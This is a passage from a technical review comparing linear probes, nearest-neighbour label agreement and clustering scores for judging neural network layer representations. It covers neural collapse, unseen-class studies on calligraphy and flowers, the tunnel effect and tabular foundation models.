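The bands and their rescaled versions differ only by a linear map, so an unpenalised probe gives them the same score. The table lists the changes to the vectors that leave each measure unchanged. Its entries hold if the same change applies to every vector, including the labelled ones, and a penalised probe keeps the same penalty strength.

| Measure | Adding one vector to all | Rotation or reflection | One scale factor for all features | A different factor per feature | Any invertible linear map |
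|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| kNN, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| kNN, cosine similarity | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| K-means with an external score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Silhouette | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Euclidean kNN or k-means after standardising | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
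| Euclidean kNN or k-means after whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Standardising removes the scores' dependence on the scale of each feature, but makes them depend on which directions are used as features. Rotating the vectors before standardising can therefore change their nearest neighbours.

Whitening is of limited use here when a representation has at least as many features as examples. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity index unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all such representations of full rank. Whitening causes a similar problem for nearest neighbours. If 500 medical scans have 2,048 features each, whitening generally puts all 500 at exactly the same distance from one another, so none has a nearest neighbour.

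Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore linear maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) attributes to earlier work the argument that it should, because the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. Large-variance directions are therefore probably not accidental, and a distance-based score contains information that an unpenalised probe discards. Those directions can still be irrelevant to a particular set of labels, as the bands show.

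### Neural collapse

The three measures agree when each class shrinks to a point, and networks trained with labels tend towards this on their training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called the pattern neural collapse. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, 480 models in all, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They describe four changes in the last layer before the class scores:

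1. The vectors of each class converge to their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The weights of the network's final linear classifier line up with the class means.
4. The classifier's decisions match those of a simple rule that picks the nearest class mean.

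The last two largely follow from the first two. Once the variation within classes is gone and the means are symmetric, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to the centred class means. These means have equal length, so the ‖c‖² term in the expansion above is the same for every class, and the class with the largest score is the one with the nearest mean.

Complete collapse makes every measure perfect if the class means are distinct. A point's nearest neighbours are at distance 0 and share its label. The best k-means solution with one cluster per class has J = 0 and recovers the classes, and the silhouette of every point is 1. By the implication above, a linear classifier is perfect too.

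The evidence that collapse improves accuracy on new images is weaker. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, continuing to train after reaching zero training error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but accuracy fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%.

### Measuring collapse

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measured collapse with the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV). For two classes, it is

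V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where μ is a class mean and v is the average squared distance of the class's points from it. It is 0 after complete collapse. For the two bands, each v is 33.3 and the squared distance between the means is 4, so V is 8.3. In general, V for the bands is a²/(12δ²), and two-cluster k-means finds the classes when V is below 1/3. Standardising lowers V to 0.25.

They proved that a low CDNV on the training classes should carry over to new images, and also to new classes if the training classes are numerous and come from the same distribution as the new ones. They also bounded the expected error of a nearest-mean classifier with k classes and n labels per class by 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With two classes, this bound is lower than the error from guessing only if V is below about 0.03, so it is too loose for most practical purposes.

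Their experiments further support the claim. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, then fitted ridge classifiers to a few labelled examples of new classes. Networks trained on more classes had lower CDNV and higher accuracy on the new classes. But on three of the four datasets, CDNV was much higher on the new classes than on the training classes. Agreement between the three measures on training classes is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on new classes.

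CDNV includes variation in every direction, even those that cannot cause errors. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) replaces it with a directional version, D, which is the variance along the line between the two class means divided by the squared distance d² between them. If each point is assigned to the nearest true class mean, it is misclassified only if it lies more than d/2 from its own class mean in the direction of the other. The variance in that direction is Dd², so by a standard inequality the probability of this is at most 4D/(1 + 4D). For the bands, D is 0, so the nearest true class mean is always the right one, although the ordinary CDNV is 8.3.

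K-means fails on the same points because it must find the centres without labels. Estimating the centres from a few labels can also fail. With 5 labels per class, each estimated mean has a standard deviation of 2.6 along the irrelevant feature, more than the distance of 2 between the classes. This error shrinks as labels are added, at a rate that depends on the ordinary CDNV.

The bands are a reasonable picture of self-supervised networks. When Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds on a subset of ImageNet, directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. So training without labels mainly reduced the variation along the lines between class means, which can cause errors, and left most of the other variation in place. A linear probe can ignore the remaining variation, but nearest neighbours and k-means cannot, so the measures can disagree more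 on self-supervised models than on supervised ones.

Papers also measure "collapse" in different ways. Papyan and colleagues multiply the within-class covariance by the pseudo-inverse of the between-class covariance, which removes every direction in which the class means do not differ. For the bands, this gives 0, the value for complete collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses the ratio of total within-class to between-class variance, which is 33.3 for the bands.

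### How far collapse goes

Later work found that collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in the 2020 experiments was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on the ImageNet subset. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time on two image and two text datasets.

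Hui and colleagues trained networks on five image datasets and found that the within-class variance of test images never fell to a negligible level, even where the variance of training images did. They conclude that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation and is weak evidence about generalisation. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Galanti and colleagues, who count a falling CDNV on new images as collapse, while Hui and colleagues require the variance to approach zero for a fixed number of training images.

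The sharper disagreement is about transfer. Hui and colleagues grouped eight CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, trained a network on those two labels, and then fine-tuned it to recognise all eight. Copies of the network saved later in training had collapsed more and were less accurate after fine-tuning. An experiment on odd and even digits gave the same result. Both tests are small, but the mechanism is clear, because a network that maps all animals to one point has discarded the differences between them. Galanti and colleagues' new classes were not subdivisions of the training classes, so nothing in training pushed them together. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) therefore measures collapse on the new task's data.

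Hui and colleagues give an extreme case. If ten equally common classes collapse to two points, five to each, no classifier on the frozen vectors can exceed 20% accuracy. Neighbour label agreement would also be about 0.2, since a vector's neighbours are a random mix of five classes. But clustering would recover 1 of the 3.32 bits in the labels, for an NMI of 0.46, which looks far better than the other two scores.

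## Scoring layers on classes the network never saw

Dyballa and colleagues scored the layers of six image networks with k-means, neighbour label agreement and a linear probe to find out how well the networks separate new classes. The same researchers had already used k-means and neighbour agreement for this purpose in a shorter paper, *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification* (Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker, 2024).

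### Fifteen classes for training, five held back

The shorter paper used more than 100,000 small images of Chinese characters, each written by one of 20 calligraphers, and the task was to name the calligrapher. Every image is ink on paper, so the network cannot rely on a telltale background, as it might with photographs of animals. The procedure was:

1. Take a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on 15 of the calligraphers until it names them with at least 95% accuracy.
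2. Draw 500 images at random from each of the other five calligraphers and record their vectors at every layer. For transformers this is the vector of the whole-image token, and for convolutional networks it is the average activation of each feature map.
3. Cluster each layer's vectors with k-means and compute the NMI between the clusters and the true calligraphers.
4. Keep the highest NMI found at any layer. Gerritz and colleagues call this number the generalisation index.

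They tested seven networks. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt V2 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer. Swin and PViT are transformers that shrink the image grid in stages, CvT adds convolutions to a transformer, and PoolFormer replaces the transformer's attention step with averaging.

| Network | Best NMI, unseen calligraphers | Best NMI, seen calligraphers | Accuracy, seen calligraphers |
|---|---|---|---|
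| PoolFormer | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| PViT | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CvT | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Swin | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The later study kept the 15-and-5 design, compared six networks and added a linear probe. The probe was trained on 500 examples from the unseen classes and tested on 360 others. The study also gave equal weight to CIFAR-100, which the shorter paper had used as a check in its appendix. The five unseen CIFAR-100 classes are sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses.

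ImageNet's 1,000 classes include yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, so the networks had probably learned something about one of the five flower classes in pre-training. The calligraphy data avoid this problem, since ImageNet has no handwriting classes.

### Accuracy on seen classes

Swin and PViT were equally accurate on the seen calligraphers, but PViT's NMI on the unseen ones was 0.15 higher. Gerritz and colleagues concluded that accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network separates new classes. By our calculation, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and unseen NMI in their table is 0.43, or 0.10 without ResNet50, which is the least accurate network and ties for the lowest NMI. This supports their conclusion only weakly, because the other six accuracies are all 0.98 or 0.99 and vary too little to predict much.

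CIFAR-100 is a better test because accuracy on the seen classes varied from 92% to 97%. Across the six networks of the later study, the rank correlation between this accuracy and NMI on the unseen flowers was 0.03 (again our calculation). With only six networks, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so this result is also compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

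Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from a larger set of experiments in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, random seed and optimiser. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on its training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on new classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes could differ widely on the new ones, and the two accuracies correlated only weakly and inconsistently.

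Chou and colleagues also tested 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. But when they trained probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and skin images, the newer weights gave the better probe only 37% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

Two geometric measurements of the ImageNet vectors did better. One is effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the points of a class vary, counting mainly the points that matter for separating classes. The other is utility, which falls towards 0 as each class shrinks to a point. The comparisons covered only the 14 architectures where one set of weights had higher values on both measurements. That set gave the better probe in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). By our count, the weights with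 higher ImageNet accuracy gave the better probe in about 32% of the same comparisons.

This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that networks whose classes are more collapsed transfer worse. But eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, for which the geometric measurements were right in 58 of 72 comparisons. For the three ViTs, they were right in only 12 of 27.

Accuracy on the seen classes still predicts performance well when the classes stay the same. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on noisy or blurred CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance.

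### Where in the network the scores peak

Dyballa and colleagues found that the layer that best separated the unseen classes depended on the architecture, and was an early layer in ViT and the last in Swin. Gerritz and colleagues had found that ResNet50, ViT, PViT and PoolFormer all did best at an intermediate layer. The curve of scores across layers had a similar shape for calligraphy and CIFAR-100, which suggests that the shape depends more on the architecture than on the images.

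With more passes over the training data during fine-tuning, test accuracy on the seen classes kept rising, while NMI on the unseen classes could level off or fall. Stopping training when accuracy peaks may therefore give a network that clusters new classes less well than an earlier checkpoint.

Dyballa and colleagues report that the three measures usually peak at the same layer. Gerritz and colleagues had found the same for k-means and neighbour agreement in almost all cases. The evidence is a set of plotted curves, which are fairly convincing for a choice among a dozen or so layers, although adjacent layers have similar vectors and tend to score alike on any measure.

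The best-layer scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using the labels of the unseen classes. Odonnat and colleagues call a score chosen this way an "oracle", an upper bound that nobody could reach without seeing the test results. Choosing the layer on half the images and scoring it on the rest would remove most of this bias.

Other groups have confirmed, using only linear probes, that the last layer is not always the best. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, by Uselis and Oh (2025), cites both calligraphy papers and reaches a similar conclusion for shifts that leave the classes unchanged, such as added noise. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found that probes for CIFAR-100 classes got worse in the late layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

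### Whether the three measures rank the networks alike

Measures that agree about the layers within a network may still disagree about which network is best. The published tables give each network's best-layer score on each measure, so we used the scores on the unseen classes to calculate the rank correlations below.

| Pair of measures | CIFAR-100 flowers | Calligraphy |
|---|---|---|
| k-means NMI and linear probe | 1.00 | 0.15 |
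| Neighbour agreement and linear probe | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| k-means NMI and neighbour agreement | 0.97 | 0.99 |

On the flowers, NMI and the probe rank the six networks identically, which unrelated measures would do by chance 1 time in 720. The coefficients of 0.97 and 0.99 between NMI and neighbour agreement are below 1 because of ties, since reversing one pair of adjacent networks would lower the coefficient to about 0.94. So these two measures never put two networks in opposite orders on either dataset.

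On calligraphy the probe gives a very different order. ConvNeXt is last by both NMI and neighbour agreement but joint second by the probe.

One likely reason is that the probe's scores are too close together to rank. On calligraphy, the six networks' probe accuracies all fall between 93% and 97%, while NMI runs from 0.50 to 0.78. The best probe classifies only about 14 more of the 360 test images correctly than the worst. If all six probes had a true accuracy of 95% and each were tested on its own random sample of 360 images, the gap between the highest and lowest score would still average about 3 points, though it would be smaller if they shared the same test images. Much of the ranking could therefore be noise. On the flowers, probe accuracy ran from 67% to 90%, a much wider spread than chance would produce.

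When a task is so easy that every model scores near the maximum, the score can no longer distinguish them. This is called saturation. A larger test set would help. The calligraphy dataset has about 5,000 images per calligrapher, and testing on 5,000 instead of 360 would reduce the standard error at 95% accuracy from 1.1 points to 0.3. Training the probe on fewer labels would also spread the scores out, but it could change the ranking, as Dubois and colleagues found.

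The disagreement may also be real. A linear classifier can easily identify the calligrapher from a network's vectors even when most of their variance comes from something else, such as which character is written. The two long bands in the previous section are an extreme case.

Converting NMI to accuracy allows a direct comparison with the probe scores. If the five classes are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, an NMI of 0.78 corresponds to a matched accuracy of about 93%, and an NMI of 0.50 to about 79%. So the best clustering on calligraphy is only about as accurate as the worst probe. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples could use any of the six networks, including the one that k-means ranks last.

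ConvNeXt's last place is also unstable. Its best NMI on the unseen calligraphers was 0.63 in the shorter paper, ahead of Swin and ResNet50, but 0.50 in the later one. The drop of 0.13 is almost half the range between the best and worst networks in the later study. ConvNeXt also has a large effect on the correlation between NMI and the probe. If it shares second place on the probe with one other network, its two ranks differ by 3.5, which gives a squared difference of 12.25. The squared differences for all six networks must add up to about 30 to give a coefficient of 0.15, so ConvNeXt contributes about 40% of that total.

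With only six networks, the correlation of 0.15 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.75 to 0.86. The calligraphy results show that the perfect agreement on the flowers may not carry over to another dataset, but they are too imprecise to prove that k-means and probes disagree in general.

### Neighbourhoods as large as a class

Gerritz and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours, to the number of examples in each class, which is 500 for the unseen calligraphers. This makes the near-perfect match between NMI and neighbour agreement less surprising. With k this large, a point scores well only if nearly all of its own class is closer to it than nearly all points from other classes. Neighbour agreement then tests whether each class forms a compact group, much as k-means does, and only weakly tests whether a point's closest neighbours share its label.

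Gerritz and colleagues introduced the neighbour score to avoid k-means' bias towards round clusters, but it has a similar weakness when k equals the class size. On the chessboard of four blobs with 250 points each, a point's 500 nearest neighbours are the other 249 points in its blob and 251 points from the adjacent blobs, which belong to the other class. Agreement is 249/500, or 0.498, which is chance level, whereas at k = 10 it would be 1.

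The two long bands give a similar result. With 500 points per band, agreement is essentially perfect at k = 10 but only 0.50 to 0.52 at k = 500, depending on the point's position. If the later study used the same rule for k, as its scores suggest, its two distance-based measures are nearly the same measure, and the fact that they agree is weak evidence that either is right. A small k, such as the 10 or 20 common in kNN evaluations, would have made the comparison more informative.

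### An agreement score stuck near 0.20

Oddly, neighbour agreement in the later study is lower on the classes the networks trained on than on the classes they never saw. On CIFAR-100, agreement for the seen classes is close to 0.20, although the networks classify those classes accurately.

This is probably because k limits how high agreement can be. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each test image has at most 99 others from its class to match. If the researchers kept k at 500, agreement could not exceed 99/500, or 0.198, even if those 99 images were the nearest neighbours. A score near 0.20 would then mean that the seen classes are almost perfectly grouped. The unseen flowers would not have this limit, because CIFAR-100 has 600 images of each flower and the researchers needed none of them for fine-tuning. With 500 images per class, the highest possible agreement is 499/500.

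This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and checking the published code could confirm it. The seen classes might instead really be badly mixed, but that is hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracy on them, and it conflicts with the shorter paper, where every network had a higher NMI on the seen calligraphers than on the unseen ones.

For the five unseen classes of 500 images each, randomly placed points would score 0.20. For the 15 seen classes of 100 images each, chance is about 0.07 and 0.20 is the maximum. The seen and unseen scores are therefore not directly comparable. This does not affect the rank correlations above, because they compare networks on the same unseen classes with the same k.

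### Fifteen training classes are few

Fine-tuning on only 15 classes may exaggerate how poorly the last layers work for new ones. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10,000 ImageNet images divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes, then fitted linear probes for other datasets at every layer. With more classes, the probes lost less accuracy in the late layers. Increasing the number of images per class while keeping 100 classes had much less effect.

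Networks also kept more of their best probe accuracy in the last layers when they were trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels rather than 32 × 32, the size of CIFAR images. Most of the widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did not lose probe accuracy in their last layers. Harun and colleagues therefore urge researchers to use high-resolution datasets with at least 100 classes.

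The networks in the calligraphy and flower experiments were pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on 15 classes of small images. When an early layer of ViT scores best, this may partly reflect the fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about which layer to use in a pre-trained network that has not been fine-tuned. Running the same measures before fine-tuning would separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning.

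The number of training classes also affects clustering. Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on varying numbers of classes and applied k-means to the vectors of classes it had not seen. They used computer-generated shapes, with classes defined by position, orientation or outline, and then bird photographs. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose with the number of training classes. It then levelled off for classes defined by position or orientation, but for outlines that changed gradually from a square to a circle, it was still rising at the largest number tested.

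On the generated shapes, new classes that fell between the training classes were easier to recover than classes outside their range, but on the bird photographs there was no consistent difference. ResNet-50 was not reliably better than the smaller ResNet-18. Sarkar and colleagues gave each cluster the label of its most common class, so their percentages are not comparable with matched accuracy.

A study with 15 training classes and five unseen ones thus covers one point on a curve that can still be rising. The unseen classes are also few and closely related, either all flowers or all calligraphers writing Chinese characters, so a network could do well on them but poorly on a broader mixture.

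No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of all three measures on unseen classes. Chou and colleagues, Harun and colleagues, and Uselis and Oh used linear probes on new data, while Sarkar and colleagues used k-means. The direct evidence that the three measures agree on unseen classes therefore comes from one research group's tests of six networks, and the probe ranked those networks differently from the other measures on one of the two datasets.

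## How the three scores change with depth

Alain and Bengio found it surprising that their probes on ResNet-50 grew more accurate so steadily with depth, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Across the network's 16 blocks, the probe error rose only once, from 76% to 77%, where the network halves the height and width of its image grid and doubles the number of channels.

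The probes predicted the same 1,000 ImageNet classes that the network had learned from labels. The steady rise with depth often disappears when researchers use new classes. For example, an early layer of ViT best separated the unseen classes in the previous section. The rise can also disappear with other kinds of pre-training or with a measure other than the linear probe.

### Three profiles of ResNet152

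Doimo applied all three kinds of measure to ResNet152, using the same 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. Neighbour label agreement, with k = 30, was 0.10 at layer 142, reached 0.72 within the next ten layers, and was 0.83 at the output, which he counts as layer 153.

Before this jump, the neighbourhoods change slowly. Between layers 10 and 142, it takes 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's 30 nearest neighbours. Just after layer 142, a single layer replaces 45% of them. The average doesn't show how much images differ. At layer 151, some images have neighbours almost entirely of their own class, while others still have hardly any neighbours of theirs.

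The late jump is common to image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In ten other networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, along with GoogleNet, agreement rose mainly near the output, and the rise was later and sharper in deeper networks. This pattern also depends on the training data. For ResNet152 trained on MNIST digits, agreement was already 0.78 on the raw pixels, and for the same network trained on CIFAR-10, it started to rise around layer 34.

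The linear probe gave a much smoother curve. Doimo trained it on five-sixths of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost in a straight line and peaked only after layer 151. A second probe, trained to tell animals from objects, stopped improving near layer 124, well before agreement on the 300 classes began to rise sharply.

For the probe, Doimo averaged each channel over all image positions, which left 1,024 numbers at layer 142, whereas the neighbour search used every activation, about 200,000 numbers. Two photographs of the same bird in opposite corners can have similar averages but very different full vectors, so part of the gap between the probe and neighbour curves may come from the averaging. The network's final averaging step replaces 69% of each image's neighbours, but it cannot change the probe's score, because the probe's inputs are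 already averages.

### Density-peak clustering

For the clustering curve, Doimo used a method that finds regions crowded with points. Unlike k-means, it needs no preset number of clusters and does not favour round ones. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the density at each point as k/(NV), where N is the number of points and V is the volume of the ball that just reaches the point's k-th nearest neighbour. The volume formula uses the data's intrinsic dimension.
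2. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and does not belong to the neighbourhood of any denser point.
3. Give every other point the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Merge two peaks if the dip in density between them is small enough to be a sampling error.

In the last step, with k = 30 and Doimo's confidence setting, a peak is kept only if it is more than five times as dense as the densest point of the dip between it and its neighbour.

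In ResNet152, the photographs form a single peak at layer 34. At layer 97 there are two large peaks, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, and at layer 142 they still hold 97% of the images. The peaks then break up, first into groups such as arachnids, insects and cars, and then into roughly one peak per class. The table compares neighbour agreement with the ARI between the peaks and the 300 classes.

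| Layer of ResNet152 | Neighbour label agreement | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.6 |

Close neighbours come to share a class a few layers before whole classes separate into clusters. The same order appears during training. At the network's output, agreement between neighbours grew mostly in the first 13 passes over the data, while ARI kept rising almost linearly, reaching 0.45 after 90 passes.

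ARI with the two-way division into animals and objects rises to 0.22 between layers 97 and 142, then falls to 0 as the two large peaks split, while the probe stays at its maximum. ARI falls because it penalises any clustering that is finer than the labels, not because the network has lost the distinction. For example, 300 perfect clusters of equal size, one per class, would score about 0.007 against a labelling that divides the classes into two equal halves. When Doimo merged the output peaks step by step, starting with the pairs separated by the shallowest dips, the animals and objects largely separated again.

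### Where the probe and the clusters part

Doimo's comparison on a ViT with 24 blocks is cleaner, because the probe, the neighbours and the clusters all used the same 1,024 numbers from the whole-image token. Changes are more gradual than in ResNet152. By block 12, about 40% of an image's neighbours share its class, but ARI is still low because one large cluster holds 40,000 images of mixed classes. Clusters that match the 300 classes begin to form around block 13, and the probe's score peaks around block 18.

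For animals against objects, the clusters start to match at about block 7 and the probe peaks at about block 11. (One passage of the thesis gives blocks 7 and 13 in the opposite order, but this conflicts with its statement that the clusters emerge before the probe peaks.)

Doimo gives two reasons why the curves differ. First, a linear probe uses labels, so it can put a boundary through evenly spread data, whereas density-peak clustering finds a group only if a sparse region surrounds it. The two long bands from the earlier section are a related case. Second, a probe cannot distinguish between layers once its accuracy has reached its ceiling, but the density peaks still change in those layers and show where the broad groups are most intact.

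In the ViT, neighbour agreement also differs between layers after the probe score has levelled off. It was flat at about 0.58 from block 15 to block 19, then rose to 0.75 at the output. Someone picking a layer for nearest-neighbour search on the training classes would choose the output based on neighbour agreement, but would have no reason to prefer it over block 18 based on the probe score.

In iGPT, the image generator trained without labels, agreement rose to 0.35 at layer 20, nearly as high as the 0.37 at AlexNet's output, and then fell to 0 at the end. The last layers probably specialise in the network's own task of predicting an image piece by piece. iGPT's density peaks do not match the 300 classes, but most of the medium-sized peaks around layer 20 contained almost only animals or almost only objects.

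Agreement and ARI can also differ at the output of a supervised network. VGG19 had higher agreement than the ViT (0.80 against 0.75) but a much lower ARI (0.33 against 0.55), because nearly two-thirds of its images stayed mostly in large clusters that mixed several classes.

### Clusters inside the training classes

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on broad classes and tested whether clustering could recover the narrower classes inside them. One of their datasets has 13 broad classes, each containing four ImageNet classes. They applied agglomerative clustering to the vectors of each broad class's validation images, using between one and ten clusters per narrow class. They calculated the AMI between the clusters and the narrow classes at each layer, and fitted a linear probe for the same classes.

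They also built a shuffled version of the dataset, in which each broad class combines four unrelated ImageNet classes. On a ResNet-50 trained on this version, probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. AMI rose overall but varied noticeably between layers of the same block. The best layer for clustering also depended on the architecture. ResNet-50 clustered best at the end, and VGG-16 at the first of its three fully connected layers, two layers before the output.

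With batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread over a batch of training images, VGG-16 reached its best score at an earlier layer, but that score was no higher. Rescaling changes distances, so it could affect clustering directly, but it also changes how the network trains, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Nguyen and Kornblith call the result perplexing.

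Training the ResNet-50 with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss left AMI about the same through most of the network but lowered it in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that squared error makes those layers overfit to the training classes. This would fit Hui and colleagues' finding that a network can collapse the differences within a broad class.

AMI was low at every layer when the broad classes were natural groups, and much higher when they were shuffled. A network can recognise a natural group by features its members share, but it may have to learn separate features for each unrelated class. The low AMI for natural groups is therefore partly a result of the training labels and does not show that clustering is a poor test in general.

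Nguyen and Kornblith also repeated the training from different random starts. The curves of AMI against depth were very similar across runs, but the clusters themselves often differed a lot. The layer with the highest AMI is therefore more reproducible than the clusters found in it.

### The tunnel effect and its later tests

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk and colleagues offer an explanation for why the last layers can be worse for new classes. They divide a deep image classifier into early layers, which make the training classes linearly separable, and later layers, which they call the tunnel. The tunnel compresses the vectors and adds little accuracy on the training classes. Compression also removes features needed for new classes, so probes for those classes become less accurate deeper in the tunnel.

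On the training classes, compression can pull each class together after the probe has stopped improving. Distance-based scores can then keep rising, as neighbour agreement did in the last blocks of Doimo's ViT. The measures may therefore be highest at the end of the network on the training classes, while on new classes the probe is most accurate at an earlier layer.

Harun and colleagues found that most widely used ImageNet networks do not show this loss. Odonnat and colleagues nevertheless found gains from earlier layers in recent models, using 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. On average, the best of all the locations they probed was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the final layer's output for a supervised ViT with 307 million parameters, and 1.7 to 2.4 points more accurate for three newer models of the same size.

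Gains over the final layer were larger on datasets where the final layer did badly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a dataset on which the final layer already scores 99% leaves almost no room for a gain. The test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is better evidence that depth itself matters, because the best layer moved earlier in the network as the corruption became more severe.

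The best probe often used a vector from inside a layer. Each transformer layer contains a small network that expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. The expanded vector just after the non-linear function gave the best probe in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the layer's output.

The expanded vector from the final layer recovered 42% of the possible gain without any search. The ordinary output of the best layer recovered only 32%, even though that layer was chosen using the test results. The expanded vector usually has several times as many features as the ordinary output, and extra features can help a probe even if they make distances less informative. Odonnat and colleagues used only linear probes, so their result is weak evidence about where kNN or clustering would work best.

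### Models for tables

With tabular foundation models, researchers can compare probes and distance-based rules on the same layers for data other than images. Such a model takes a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the other rows in one pass, without training on that table.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on up to 49 classification datasets. In each layer of one model, Mitra, they fitted a linear probe and also classified rows in two other ways, by the nearest class mean and by a vote among the five nearest neighbours (5-NN). The class-mean rule is not clustering, because it uses labels to find its centres. The scores are accuracies averaged over 45 datasets.

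| Layer of Mitra v1 | Linear probe | Nearest class mean | 5-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| 9 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.684 | 0.704 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| 12 | 0.676 | 0.683 | 0.733 |

The probe peaks at layer 9, the class-mean rule at layer 7 and 5-NN at layer 11. At the probe's best layer, the other two rules score about one percentage point below their own peaks, a smaller drop than at the last layer. In a second release of the same model, the probe and the class-mean rule peaked at the same layers as before, but the 5-NN peak moved from layer 11 to layer 7. The small differences between the top layers may not be stable enough to support a general rule about which measure peaks first.

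TabICLv2 has a nearly flat 5-NN curve, with an accuracy of 0.824 after the first of its 12 main blocks and 0.856 after the last. The class-mean rule starts lower, at 0.761, and reaches 0.854. As in ResNet152, close neighbours share a label before the classes become compact, but in TabICLv2 all the rules are most accurate after the last block.

The probe and nearest-neighbour scores differ much more in TabPFNv2. Its probe accuracy rises from 0.467 at layer 8 to 0.780 at layer 9 and 0.798 at layer 10, then falls to 0.602 at layer 11, the last layer. At layer 9, a 5-NN vote matches the model's own predictions on only 56% of test rows. Since the model's accuracy is about 85%, 5-NN accuracy at that layer can be at most about 71%, well below the probe's 78%.

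The nearest-neighbour score improves with a different distance measure. When Biloš and colleagues learned a linear transformation of the layer-9 vectors that brings rows of the same class together, the 5-NN vote agreed with the model on 74% of rows. This suggests that much of the class information was already in the vectors but that ordinary distance gave it too little weight.

Early layers can also contain class information that the model's output stage, or decoder, cannot yet use. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained a separate decoder for every layer of six tabular models. These decoders predicted well from early layers, where the original decoder did poorly. Rows in the same class were more similar on average than rows in different classes, and this gap generally kept growing with depth. A distance-based score would therefore be higher in later layers,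 even though a trained decoder could work from earlier ones.

### Language models

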